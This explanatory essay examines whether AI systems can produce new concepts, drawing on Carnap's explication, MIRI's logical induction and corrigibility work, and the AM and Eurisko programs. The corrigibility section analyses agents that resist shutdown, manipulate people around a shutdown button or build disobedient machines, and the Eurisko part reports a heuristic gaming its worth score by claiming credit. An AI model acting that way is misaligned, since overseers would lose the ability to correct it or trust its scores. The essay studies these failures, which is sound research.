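# Evidence on AI systems proposing new definitions, conjectures and theoretical frameworks

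## What definitions, conjectures and frameworks are, and why alignment research needs new ones

Computer programs have proposed mathematical concepts and conjectures since the 1970s, and AI systems now solve famous open problems. But before anyone can prove a theorem, somebody has to choose the terms in it, and in a young subject that choice can be most of the work. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers want, is a young subject, and some of its researchers think its central terms are still too muddled to reason with. If they are right, the field needs better concepts more urgently than it needs more theorems, and it matters a good deal whether AI systems can help develop those concepts.

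### Four things a theorist can produce

A conjecture is a precise statement that its author believes true but has not proved. Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, in its modern form, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The words "even", "sum" and "prime" were all in use before Goldbach wrote. A person or program proposing a conjecture like this one works with existing terms and adds none. The conjecture is also easy to test. For example, 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3, and 8 is 3 + 5. A single even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes would disprove it.

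A composed definition introduces a new term for a combination of existing terms. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its proper divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Anything said with the word "perfect" could be said with the longer phrase instead, but the definition reflects someone's judgment that this combination, out of infinitely many possible ones, was worth naming.

An explication replaces an informal concept with an exact one that is more useful. The term comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and one of his standard examples is fish. The everyday concept, which used to include whales, works well for a fishmonger. Biologists needed a different one, as Brun recounts in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015), and adopted a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales.

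A framework is a set of definitions and assumptions that determines which questions people can ask and what counts as an answer. For example, a logician who wants to make "valid argument" exact usually can't just add a definition to an existing theory. The logician has to build a logic, with its own formal language and rules, in which validity can be defined. Whether an argument about Socrates is valid then becomes a question about formulas. People can also ask whether a formula is a fair translation of the argument, which they couldn't ask before.

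These products differ in kind, and skill at producing one need not be evidence of skill at producing another. A program can check a conjecture against thousands of cases. It can also compose definitions by rule, but it then needs a way to pick out the good ones. An explication gives an exact version of an inexact notion that people already use outside the formal system, and because that notion is inexact, no proof can show that the exact version matches it. Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check, can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition is the right one. A framework has to be judged by the standards scientists use to choose between whole theories, such as consistency, scope and explanatory power.

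Brun points out that explications often include a definition but are never just definitions. A definition relates a new term to the words that define it, while an explication also involves the old concept that the new one replaces. The same formula can therefore serve as either, depending on what someone does with it. If a program combines "collection", "pair" and "none left over" to define the relation that holds between two collections when their members pair off exactly, it has composed a definition. Seeing that this relation settles centuries-old questions about infinite size is a further step, and if a person takes it, the explication is the person's. Anyone who credits a machine with a new concept should therefore ask whether the machine or a person took that step.

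### What makes an explication good

Carnap divided the work into two steps. The theorist first clarifies the old notion informally, with examples, and decides which use of it to replace. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for instance, covers "true sentence" but not "true friend". The theorist then introduces the exact replacement, for which Carnap gave four criteria.

The replacement should be similar enough to the old notion that people can use it in the contexts that matter, though Carnap allowed considerable differences, as in the whale example. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that theorists can state many laws or generalisations with it, as physicists can with temperature in degrees but could not with "warm". It should also be simple, but simplicity only decides between candidates that already do well on the other three criteria.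 All four criteria are matters of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap.

Carnap's work on what it means for evidence to "confirm" a hypothesis is a fair sample of what the method can do. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that a few truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other, so that a report of rain in Oslo would confirm a theory of the tides. Take any evidence E and any hypothesis H, however unrelated. E surely confirms itself. "E and H" implies E, and evidence that confirms what a claim implies would seem to confirm the claim, so E confirms "E and H". But "E and H" also implies H, and whatever confirms a claim would seem to confirm what follows from it, so E confirms H.

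Carnap's way out was to notice two notions under one word, and to write both in terms of probability:

- E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some chosen threshold.
- E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), so that the evidence has raised the probability of H.

The step from E to "E and H" is sound in the incremental sense, because P(E and H | E) equals P(E and H) divided by P(E), which is larger than P(E and H) as long as E was not certain beforehand and "E and H" was not impossible. The step from "E and H" to H is sound in the absolute sense, because given E, H is at least as probable as "E and H". Neither sense makes both steps sound, and the paradox depends on switching between them without noticing. The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Carnap later admitted to having mixed them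 up in parts of the first edition of the book in which he explicated them.

Peter Strawson objected that to replace an ordinary concept with an exact one is "to change the subject", not to solve the problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that vanishes when stated more precisely was never a real one. That reply seems right for "confirms". But Strawson's objection matters in practice for alignment, where a theorem about an exactly defined "agent" is of little use if the AI systems that companies build do not fit the definition.

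Carnap's method also yields no uniquely correct answer, because several explications of one notion can coexist for different purposes. To ask which serves better, a theorist has to use some language other than that of the candidates, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Howard Stein. A program that can only combine the terms of a fixed vocabulary therefore cannot express that question.

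### Deconfusion and agent foundations

Alignment researchers usually call this kind of progress deconfusion. In a research update written with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, Nate Soares (2018) used the term for work that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. How can 8 plus infinity still be infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides? Neither Soares at the age of ten nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could make sense of these questions. Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century made sense of them by treating two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each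 old number n with n + 8. Everything has a partner, so the eight extra objects have not changed the size. Infinity minus infinity, however, has no single value. Removing infinitely many of the whole numbers can leave nothing (if we remove them all), eight numbers (if we remove everything above 8), or infinitely many (if we remove the even ones). We therefore can't subtract infinity from both sides.

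Soares could think about infinity without confusion by the age of twenty. He doesn't claim to be a better mathematician than those of 1700, only to have learned concepts developed since then. On this view, much of the value of deconfusion is that one person can pass it on to another. Michael Faraday had sound intuitions about electromagnetism that filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read them and put the content into a few equations, which other people could then build on. Explications and frameworks, in the sense used above, are the usual means of achieving deconfusion.

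Soares offers one argument for why alignment needs new concepts. He argues that very capable AI will have enormous power to optimize the world, and that the greater this power, the more precisely its builders must be able to aim it. Yet Soares could not explain "optimization" or "aiming" under pressure without risk of talking nonsense. Developers can build such a system without these concepts, so the difficulty of working them out doesn't protect anyone. Evolution produced human brains without a model of what a brain is, and humans came to pursue things that were only correlated with reproduction, and invented birth control.

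One of Soares's examples of this confusion is the Go program AlphaGo. Nobody worries that AlphaGo will take over the world, because in some sense it reasons about a Go board and not about reality. But it is unclear what reasoning about reality requires. It can't require correct physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers managed without it. It may require an internal model of the whole world, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's model of a forest full of spirits counts and a model of a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer, and suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

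Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are, is the branch of alignment research that addresses such questions directly. MIRI's first programme for the field, the 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, called for theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never foresaw. Much of the work addresses cases where textbook models fail. Those models typically assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and is separate from its environment, but neither is true of any physical machine. Soares's examples of progress include logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved, and an early statement of corrigibility, the problem of designing a system that accepts correction.

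The field has no settled framework. In *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth note that it is often called pre-paradigmatic, and say they are unsure what a paradigm would be for a subject closer to mathematics than to science. Alex Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

### Whether such research helps

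*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates several claims that proponents have made. Of those that make the research a priority, the weakest is that less confusion about agency would help people avoid and fix safety problems, even if no exact theory ever arrives. A stronger claim is that there will be a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that its makers understand. The strongest is that a theory could predict roughly what any advanced system will do, whoever builds it and however opaque it is. Abram Demski, a longtime agent-foundations researcher quoted in the paper, doubts that there is one true notion of rationality or intelligence to find, but works on the subject anyway because the confusion remains.

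The critics whom Rice and Manheim cite object for different reasons. Rohin Shah expects the theories to remain too imprecise to build further theory on. Paul Christiano sees reasons to think that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case there may be no elegant theory to discover. Daniel Dewey doubted that even an exact theory would apply to real AI systems. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which does not seem to have been useful in such systems. Richard Ngo objects that research on current machine learning may also reduce confusion.

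Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help the field, and compares it to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers. An anonymous commenter under the essay replied that mathematics with no contact with reality gives a false sense of rigour, that humans and current AI models are both available as test cases, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Another reader, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that began in armchair reasoning, from Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity to Turing machines. The commenter replied that experiments then sorted the good ideas from the bad. That seems the stronger argument for physics, but it is less effective against the example of Turing machines. Soares had already conceded in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with only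 weak support from demonstrations.

Lack of time has been the most damaging consideration. In 2017 MIRI began a new, software-based research programme, and Soares explained the reasoning in a 2018 update. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quotes Soares as saying that by December 2020 the programme had "largely failed". MIRI had by then lost much of its hope that technical work would succeed in time, and it moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Later in 2024, Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent-foundations team. Others continue this work, including a group called Dovetail, whose mission, quoted in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025), is to understand AI agents through foundational mathematics.

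The newest answer to the problem of time is to let AI do the work. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme is worth having, because people can hand it to capable AI researchers when those arrive, and the more people have clarified by then, the better they can direct the work. Commenters objected that a mistaken programme might entrench bad ideas, and that the AI systems may not be trustworthy. Nesov's argument also depends on what those systems can do. If they can make a half-formed concept exact, unfinished work in agent foundations could become useful quickly. If they can only prove things in the vocabulary people give them, people will still have to name the problem, which Soares called "half the battle". It therefore matters which of the four products AI systems have delivered so far, and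 who did the rest of the work.

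## How a deconfusion result is made: logical induction and corrigibility

It is easier to tell who did the conceptual work behind a result when that work is divided into steps. Two MIRI projects left records detailed enough to do this. The work on logical induction ended in 2016 with an exact definition that does most of what people had wanted from one. The work on corrigibility produced a clear problem and an ingenious formula in 2015, but the formula failed, and no replacement seems to have been generally accepted.

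### What it could mean for a conjecture to be probable

Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other tempted mathematicians to feel surer of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the question of how much surer they should have been.

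Probability theory has no usable answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The law works for a reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once, and who can therefore be unsure how a coin landed but not about a digit that can be calculated. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

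Each later proposal had a problem. Ian Hacking and others suggested applying the law only after someone has proved that A implies B, but that doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. Bruno de Finetti had argued that beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker can use them to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose the believer money. Ellery Eells pointed out that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the believer doesn't, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities with attractive properties, but Sawin and Demski showed that no program can even approximate them.

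Requiring only that beliefs eventually become correct is also too weak. A program could give every statement probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Its belief about each theorem would eventually be correct, but would be useless until the program found the proof.

Because nobody knew what would count as a solution, theorists had listed desiderata and looked for conflicts among them. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata, many of them decades old. The last column gives the outcome for their own definition.

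| Desideratum | What it requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and keep refining them | Built in |
| Coherence in the limit | Given endless time, the probabilities become logically consistent | Theorem |
| Approximate coherence | Claims that exclude each other get at most 100% between them, even before anyone settles either | Theorem |
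| Statistical patterns | "The nth digit of π is a 7" gets about 10% for large n | Theorem |
| Calibration | About 30% of the claims rated at 30% turn out true | Theorem |
| Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof | Theorem |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets more than zero | Theorem |
| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions match Solomonoff's ideal but uncomputable predictor | Theorem |
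| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Theorem |
| Introspection | The reasoner knows what it knows | Theorem |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Theorem |
| Approximate inexploitability | No practical betting scheme can drain the reasoner's money | Built in |
| Gaifman inductivity | Belief in "every x has this property" approaches certainty as the examples seen approach all of them | Not met |
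| Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use | Not met |
| Decision rationality | Effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
| Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers to "what if Fermat's Last Theorem were false?" | Unclear |
| Old evidence | A new theory gets credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

No definition could have met the whole list, because computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot all hold at once. Part of the work was deciding which of the three to give up.

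### The logical induction criterion

The definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner assigns the statement a probability of 75% that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process, such as a theorem prover, adds to a list of proved statements. Traders see all the prices so far and buy or sell shares. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

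Some shares will never pay out, because nobody will ever prove or disprove the statement, so a trader's holdings have to be valued another way. Each day, they are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and all such assignments, these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

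Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover establishes that statement, the trader could in principle lose everything spent so far. After that, each 50-cent share is worth $1, so the profit grows without limit while the sum at risk stays fixed. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once the prover has established "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment.

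But prices and trades depend on each other. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is worth $1 and everybody should buy, while at 50 cents it is worthless and everybody should sell. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only strategies that vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Their algorithm pools a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and finds prices each day that keep the supertrader from exploiting the market. This shows that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

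The theorems in the table all have much the same proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, explains that if prices fail to reflect a pattern that a program can find efficiently, some trader can make money from the pattern, so the prices must come to reflect it. For example, suppose the price of φ keeps swinging from below p − ε to above p + ε and back. A trader who buys low and sells high gains at least 2ε on every swing. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price must settle down.

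One theorem shows that a logical inductor can learn a pattern long before the prover can confirm the later cases. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the only way to prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 may be to run the program, which could take far more than n days. Yet the probability that the logical inductor assigns on day n to the claim about input n approaches 1 as n grows.

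Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the desiderata, computability and inexploitability, and the other ten followed. That is good evidence for the definition. A definition that listed all twelve as requirements would have met them trivially and taught nobody anything. Other people had also written about the ten long before, so the team is less likely to have chosen them to fit the result. However, the team did choose the exact version of each, and many hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

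The definition also leaves many questions open. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no way to choose which problems to work on. It explains little about where new theories come from, because it "invents" them by going through every efficient method of spotting patterns. Soares called logical induction an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer.

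The published paper presents the criterion first and the algorithm later, but the discovery came from a search for an algorithm. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* describes looking for one that would pass the Benford test and also be coherent in the limit. To pass the test, an algorithm must assign a probability of about 30%, as Benford's law predicts, to the claim that a number too large to compute begins with a 1. The first algorithm to do both had nearly all the properties in the final paper, and the team then spent six months cleaning up the theory. One reader of the history found the jump to markets the most surprising part, but it had a precedent in Dutch book arguments, which Garrabrant and colleagues credit as a key inspiration.

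Outsiders could soon explain the idea. In *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarized it in a few lines as a market in "mathematical truth futures". A good summary shows that the concept can spread beyond the people who developed it, but it isn't yet uptake, in the sense of new work built on the concept.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

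An agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, usually has a reason to resist correction, because it will score better by its current function if it keeps that function and keeps running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it should accept changes and shutdown, not deceive its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and ensure that any new systems it builds also meet these requirements.

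They rejected two easy answers. The first was to make the agent unsure of its goal. Suppose programmers tell such an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and plan to object if it does something alarming. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. The second was to add penalties for deception, which would only give the agent a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

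Soares and colleagues then shrank the problem to a toy model. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. They didn't expect to fit real systems with such a button, but wanted a small case in which to study incentives. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

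1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

Simply using U_N before a press and U_S after one doesn't work. If shutdown scores too low, the agent will pay to keep people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something frightening. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* removes both incentives by making the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, with a for the agent's first action:

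- U = U_N if nobody presses the button.
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does.
- f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the expected value of U_N, given that the agent took action a and nobody pressed the button. If an action is worth 10 without a press and 2 with one, then f(a) is 8, and the agent expects 10 either way. After a press, later choices can't change f(a), so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any U_N, however little, to change the probability of a press.

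The formula fails in two ways. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. In normal operation, machines that ignore the button are worth 10.1 and machines that obey it are worth 10. After a press, the disobedient machines are worth −100 and the obedient ones 0. The formula fully compensates the agent for whatever it loses when the button is pressed, so the agent values the disobedient machines at 10.1 and the obedient ones at 10. It therefore builds the disobedient ones, which violates the fourth desideratum.

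The other failure can be shown with a coin toss in which, under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. An agent that just watches the toss expects 5. Suppose it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The formula makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm and arranges its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails, which the third desideratum was meant to exclude.

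The theorem about actions that sacrifice some U_N to change the chance of a button press is still correct, but such actions are only part of what people mean by manipulation. The formal condition was too narrow, which became clear only from comparing an example involving a coin with the informal desideratum.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results follow directly from maximising expected utility, without exotic assumptions about agents, so the trouble isn't limited to shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of conditional reasoning might solve the coin problem, but the machinery problem looked harder. An agent that maximises exactly U_N before a press will spend nothing on keeping its machines obedient, so the last two desiderata conflict. Requiring obedience "at all costs" wouldn't help, since the agent might then spend huge resources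 repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They suspected that the eventual theory would look nothing like a combination of two utility functions.

Later proposals have mostly changed the problem. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, which would give the AI the incentive that the third desideratum forbids. They argue that the design avoids some dangerous side-goals and provides a tripwire for dangerous capabilities, and that its makers can deal with the obvious risk that the AI will manipulate people into shutting it down. Other theorists have refined indifference, which removes the incentive to control the button, but an indifferent agent may still neglect equipment that it needs only during shutdown. More recent work ranks safety above task performance in separate parts of the agent's goal, and finds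 that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after someone has hacked it. These are advances, but they start from different desiderata or assumptions, so it is hard to say that any of them solves the original problem.

### The steps

Both projects involved the same kinds of work, and a claim that an AI system has done conceptual research can be checked against each kind.

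1. *Notice the confusion.* Someone finds that the usual terms give absurd answers or none, as Good did with probability.
2. *Gather desiderata.* People say what an answer should achieve, and collect examples that any answer must handle.
3. *Propose a definition.* This often means borrowing a structure from elsewhere, such as a market.
4. *Test it.* Theorems show what follows from the definition, and cases show whether that is what anyone wanted.
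5. *Revise.* If a test fails, either the definition or a desideratum has to change.
6. *Pass it on.* Other people learn the concept and use it without its inventors' help.

The order isn't strict, since Garrabrant had a working algorithm before there was a clean criterion. Steps 3 to 5 usually form a loop, which Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes as a game in which Builder proposes a plan and Breaker looks for a counterexample. Early rounds are informal and later ones are formal. Logical induction has completed every step, while corrigibility has spent more than ten years between steps 3 and 5.

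Computers can check only the theorems in step 4 with certainty. The first two steps are easy to overlook when assigning credit. By 2016, philosophers and logicians had spent more than sixty years working out what a theory of logical uncertainty should do. A system that turns a list of those requirements into a good definition has done something impressive, but it started at step 3.

### Formalising too early

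In an August 2021 essay listed on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, warned against going straight to step 3. Exact definitions feel like progress, so a researcher who is tired of vague argument can write down an ad hoc definition and then study it, forgetting the idea behind it. Shimi admitted to having done this with "goal-directedness", until the researcher John Wentworth objected. A related mistake is to judge the definition as a mathematician would, by its elegance, generality or sophistication. In Shimi's view, most good formal work in alignment needs only basic tools such as graphs and probability.

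Most of Shimi's remedies involve formalising later or in several ways. Garrabrant had described keeping ideas vague until they become clear. In the meantime, it helps to list things that do and don't fall under the concept. A researcher can also assume that the definition has failed and look for where, or build several toy models that contradict each other. Wentworth recommended formalising a concept separately for at least three uses before unifying the results. Shimi gave philosophers and social scientists the opposite advice, to formalise more.

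One reader doubted that deconfusion and formalization are so easily separated, since anyone who is no longer confused should find the formal version easy to write. Shimi replied that many applications never need one. The reader may be right about where deconfusion ends, but Shimi's point is about how people get there, and the shutdown problem supports it. The coin example revealed a problem because Soares and colleagues had kept their informal desiderata to compare with the formula. The warning should matter even more for a system that can write a plausible definition in seconds.

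### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

What could count as a test in step 4 depends on what kind of subject agent foundations is. Altair argues that it studies something real, but with almost entirely mathematical methods, because what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of. On this view, it differs both from science, where researchers look for a theory that explains observations and predicts new ones, and from mathematics, where they derive theorems from axioms that needn't describe anything real.

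Altair adds that physicists see phenomena and look for laws, while people studying AI already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what phenomena will result. On this view, researchers lack understanding rather than data. Altair thinks some experience is still necessary. Archimedes could not have developed the theory of computation, in his view, but people in the nineteenth century could have, when Charles Babbage was designing mechanical computers.

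Altair's comparison with the theory of computation drew further objections. One was that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. Another reader compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter also can't be studied by experiment. Altair had presented Alan Turing as trying to help build better computers, but others pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical machines came later. Altair accepted that this account might be wrong. A further objection was that agents might resemble complex systems, which researchers often have to simulate and observe because they can't prove enough about them.

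Altair responded to the string theory comparison by saying that the work aims for a theory with testable predictions about present and near-future systems, but that after more than three years there was no theory yet to test. In the meantime, Altair constantly asks whether each assumption matches reality. This is a reasonable account of early research, but it gives outsiders little evidence by which to judge the work.

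The history of the shutdown problem partly supports each side. Finding the arm and the coin required no laboratory, and no experiment would have strengthened the refutation. But the refutation applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and only observation can settle how closely real AI systems resemble such agents.

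## Programs that build definitions from rules: AM, Eurisko and HR

A program can work with a concept if it has a test for it. The test for "even number", for example, can be a few lines of code that take a number and return true or false. Because a program can also edit code, it can change one test into another, treat the result as the definition of a new concept, and look for things that pass. If it takes a test for sets whose members are all sets and replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets a test for lists whose members are all lists, without anyone having to think of that concept first.

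Almost all such edits are worthless. Henri Poincaré thought that a mathematician's real work was choosing among combinations, by rules too delicate for any machine to apply. Douglas Lenat's program AM was an attempt to write such rules down. *Results* (1976), the chapter of his doctoral thesis that reports what AM produced, opens with Poincaré's passage on these rules.

### AM

AM starts with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). It has no concept of number or proof. Each concept is a form with about 25 blanks for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on, and most of the blanks are empty at first. AM fills them by applying 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One is to try a weaker test if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it. Another is to pick out the inputs that give extreme outputs, for any function whose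 outputs can be ordered. If the function gives a number's divisors, ordered by how many there are, the inputs at one extreme are the primes, and those at the other are the highly composite numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number.

Some heuristics propose tasks, such as "fill in examples of set union", and attach reasons to them. AM keeps the tasks on a list called the agenda, carries out the one with the best reasons, and repeats. Finishing a task often creates new concepts, which have their own blanks to fill in and so lead to more tasks.

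One run went from sets to arithmetic roughly as follows:

1. AM looked for pairs of equal objects and found few, so it generated weaker versions of equality. Two lists are equal if their first members match and the remaining lists are equal. Without the comparison of members, the test passes any two lists of the same length.
2. AM then constructed a standard form for objects of the same size, by replacing every member with the symbol T. The results are bags of T's, a bag being a collection that allows repeats but ignores order. A bag of three T's can serve as the number 3.
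3. Operations on bags, restricted to these special bags, became arithmetic. Pooling two bags is addition. Pooling one copy of a bag for each member of another is multiplication.
4. Running multiplication backwards gave all the ways to factor a number, and hence its divisors. AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. Those with exactly two were the primes.

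AM produced conjectures by the same process. Every number that AM found with exactly three divisors was a perfect square. When AM kept only the factorisations into primes, each number had exactly one, as the unique factorisation theorem states. A similar step with sums led to a statement labelled "Goldbach's conjecture".

The user gave AM's concepts and conjectures their familiar names, renaming its standard bags "Numbers" and naming "Squaring", "Divisors" and both of the famous conjectures. The user also supplied fast methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors when AM's own were too slow.

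The statement labelled Goldbach's conjecture in AM's run may be weaker than the conjecture itself. AM had defined the inverse of addition as all the bags of positive numbers with a given sum, and it found that for even numbers these always included a bag of primes. Taken literally, that is trivial, because every positive even number is a sum of 2s. A footnote in *Results* mentions sums of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture requires, so AM's search may have been limited to pairs, but the definitions listed for the run don't include that restriction.

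Lenat also chose the run, which was better than average and perhaps the best. It still contains long dead ends and a false conjecture, that numbers whose product is a square must both be squares (2 × 8 = 16 is a counterexample). By Lenat's own account, AM found nothing on its own that was new to mathematics.

Rediscovery is also weak evidence here because whoever writes the heuristics already knows about primes and may unintentionally build in a path to them. Lenat was aware of this danger, but in his thesis he also suggested collecting heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries, which would make it worse. The best evidence against this concern is an experiment in which Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there as in its original domain.

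### What did the work

AM was hard for other researchers to learn from. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The introduction to their article, as reprinted in Partridge (1990), describes the wider habit in AI research that they were objecting to. A researcher writes a complicated program, publishes a tidy theory of how it works, and offers the program as support for the theory, although in some cases the two don't match in detail.

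In reply, Lenat accepted many of the detailed criticisms and their general moral, but regretted that the critics had used AM to make it. Lenat maintained that the control structure was as published, but that the thesis had described the rules too thinly. For example, the figure of 243 heuristics counted them as written out for readers, while the code contained about 150, some of them very large. This seems a bigger concession than Lenat made it sound. The heuristics were supposed to contain AM's judgment, and if readers can't see what is inside the large ones, they can't easily tell how much of a discovery a person had prepared in advance.

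In his reply, Lenat also said that a basic source of AM's power, which the thesis had not emphasised, was writing and testing tiny programs in the language Lisp. Lenat (1983) developed this argument in *EURISKO*, and made the same case with John Seely Brown that year. On this account, AM was searching through short Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, and many common mathematical functions are very short when written in it, so a small edit to a useful function has a good chance of producing another. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like "a fluke".

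AM's starting concepts also helped it discover arithmetic. They included bags, which are the natural form for the inputs to addition and multiplication because repeats matter but order and grouping do not. Lenat concluded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance.

The diagnosis also explains why AM stalled. As it built concepts on top of concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines of Lisp to half a page, and an edit to that much code rarely produces anything useful. Lenat considered finding new heuristics suited to the new subjects, and also choosing new basic terms that would make the long definitions short again. Mathematicians do something like this when they adopt a good framework, but AM had no way to change its basic terms.

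### Eurisko

Lenat tried the new heuristics first. Eurisko, a project conceived in 1976, treats heuristics as concepts like any other, so heuristics can modify heuristics. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, both large blocks of code, and random edits broke them. Lenat gradually split these blocks into dozens of specialised slots. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants began to appear.

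Eurisko once generalised a successful heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version passed its first check more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It tested these in turn and kept one that prohibited this change in any heuristic's conditions. The scoring could also go wrong. A heuristic called H59 reached nearly the highest possible worth score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat had to put some of the code where the heuristics couldn't change it.

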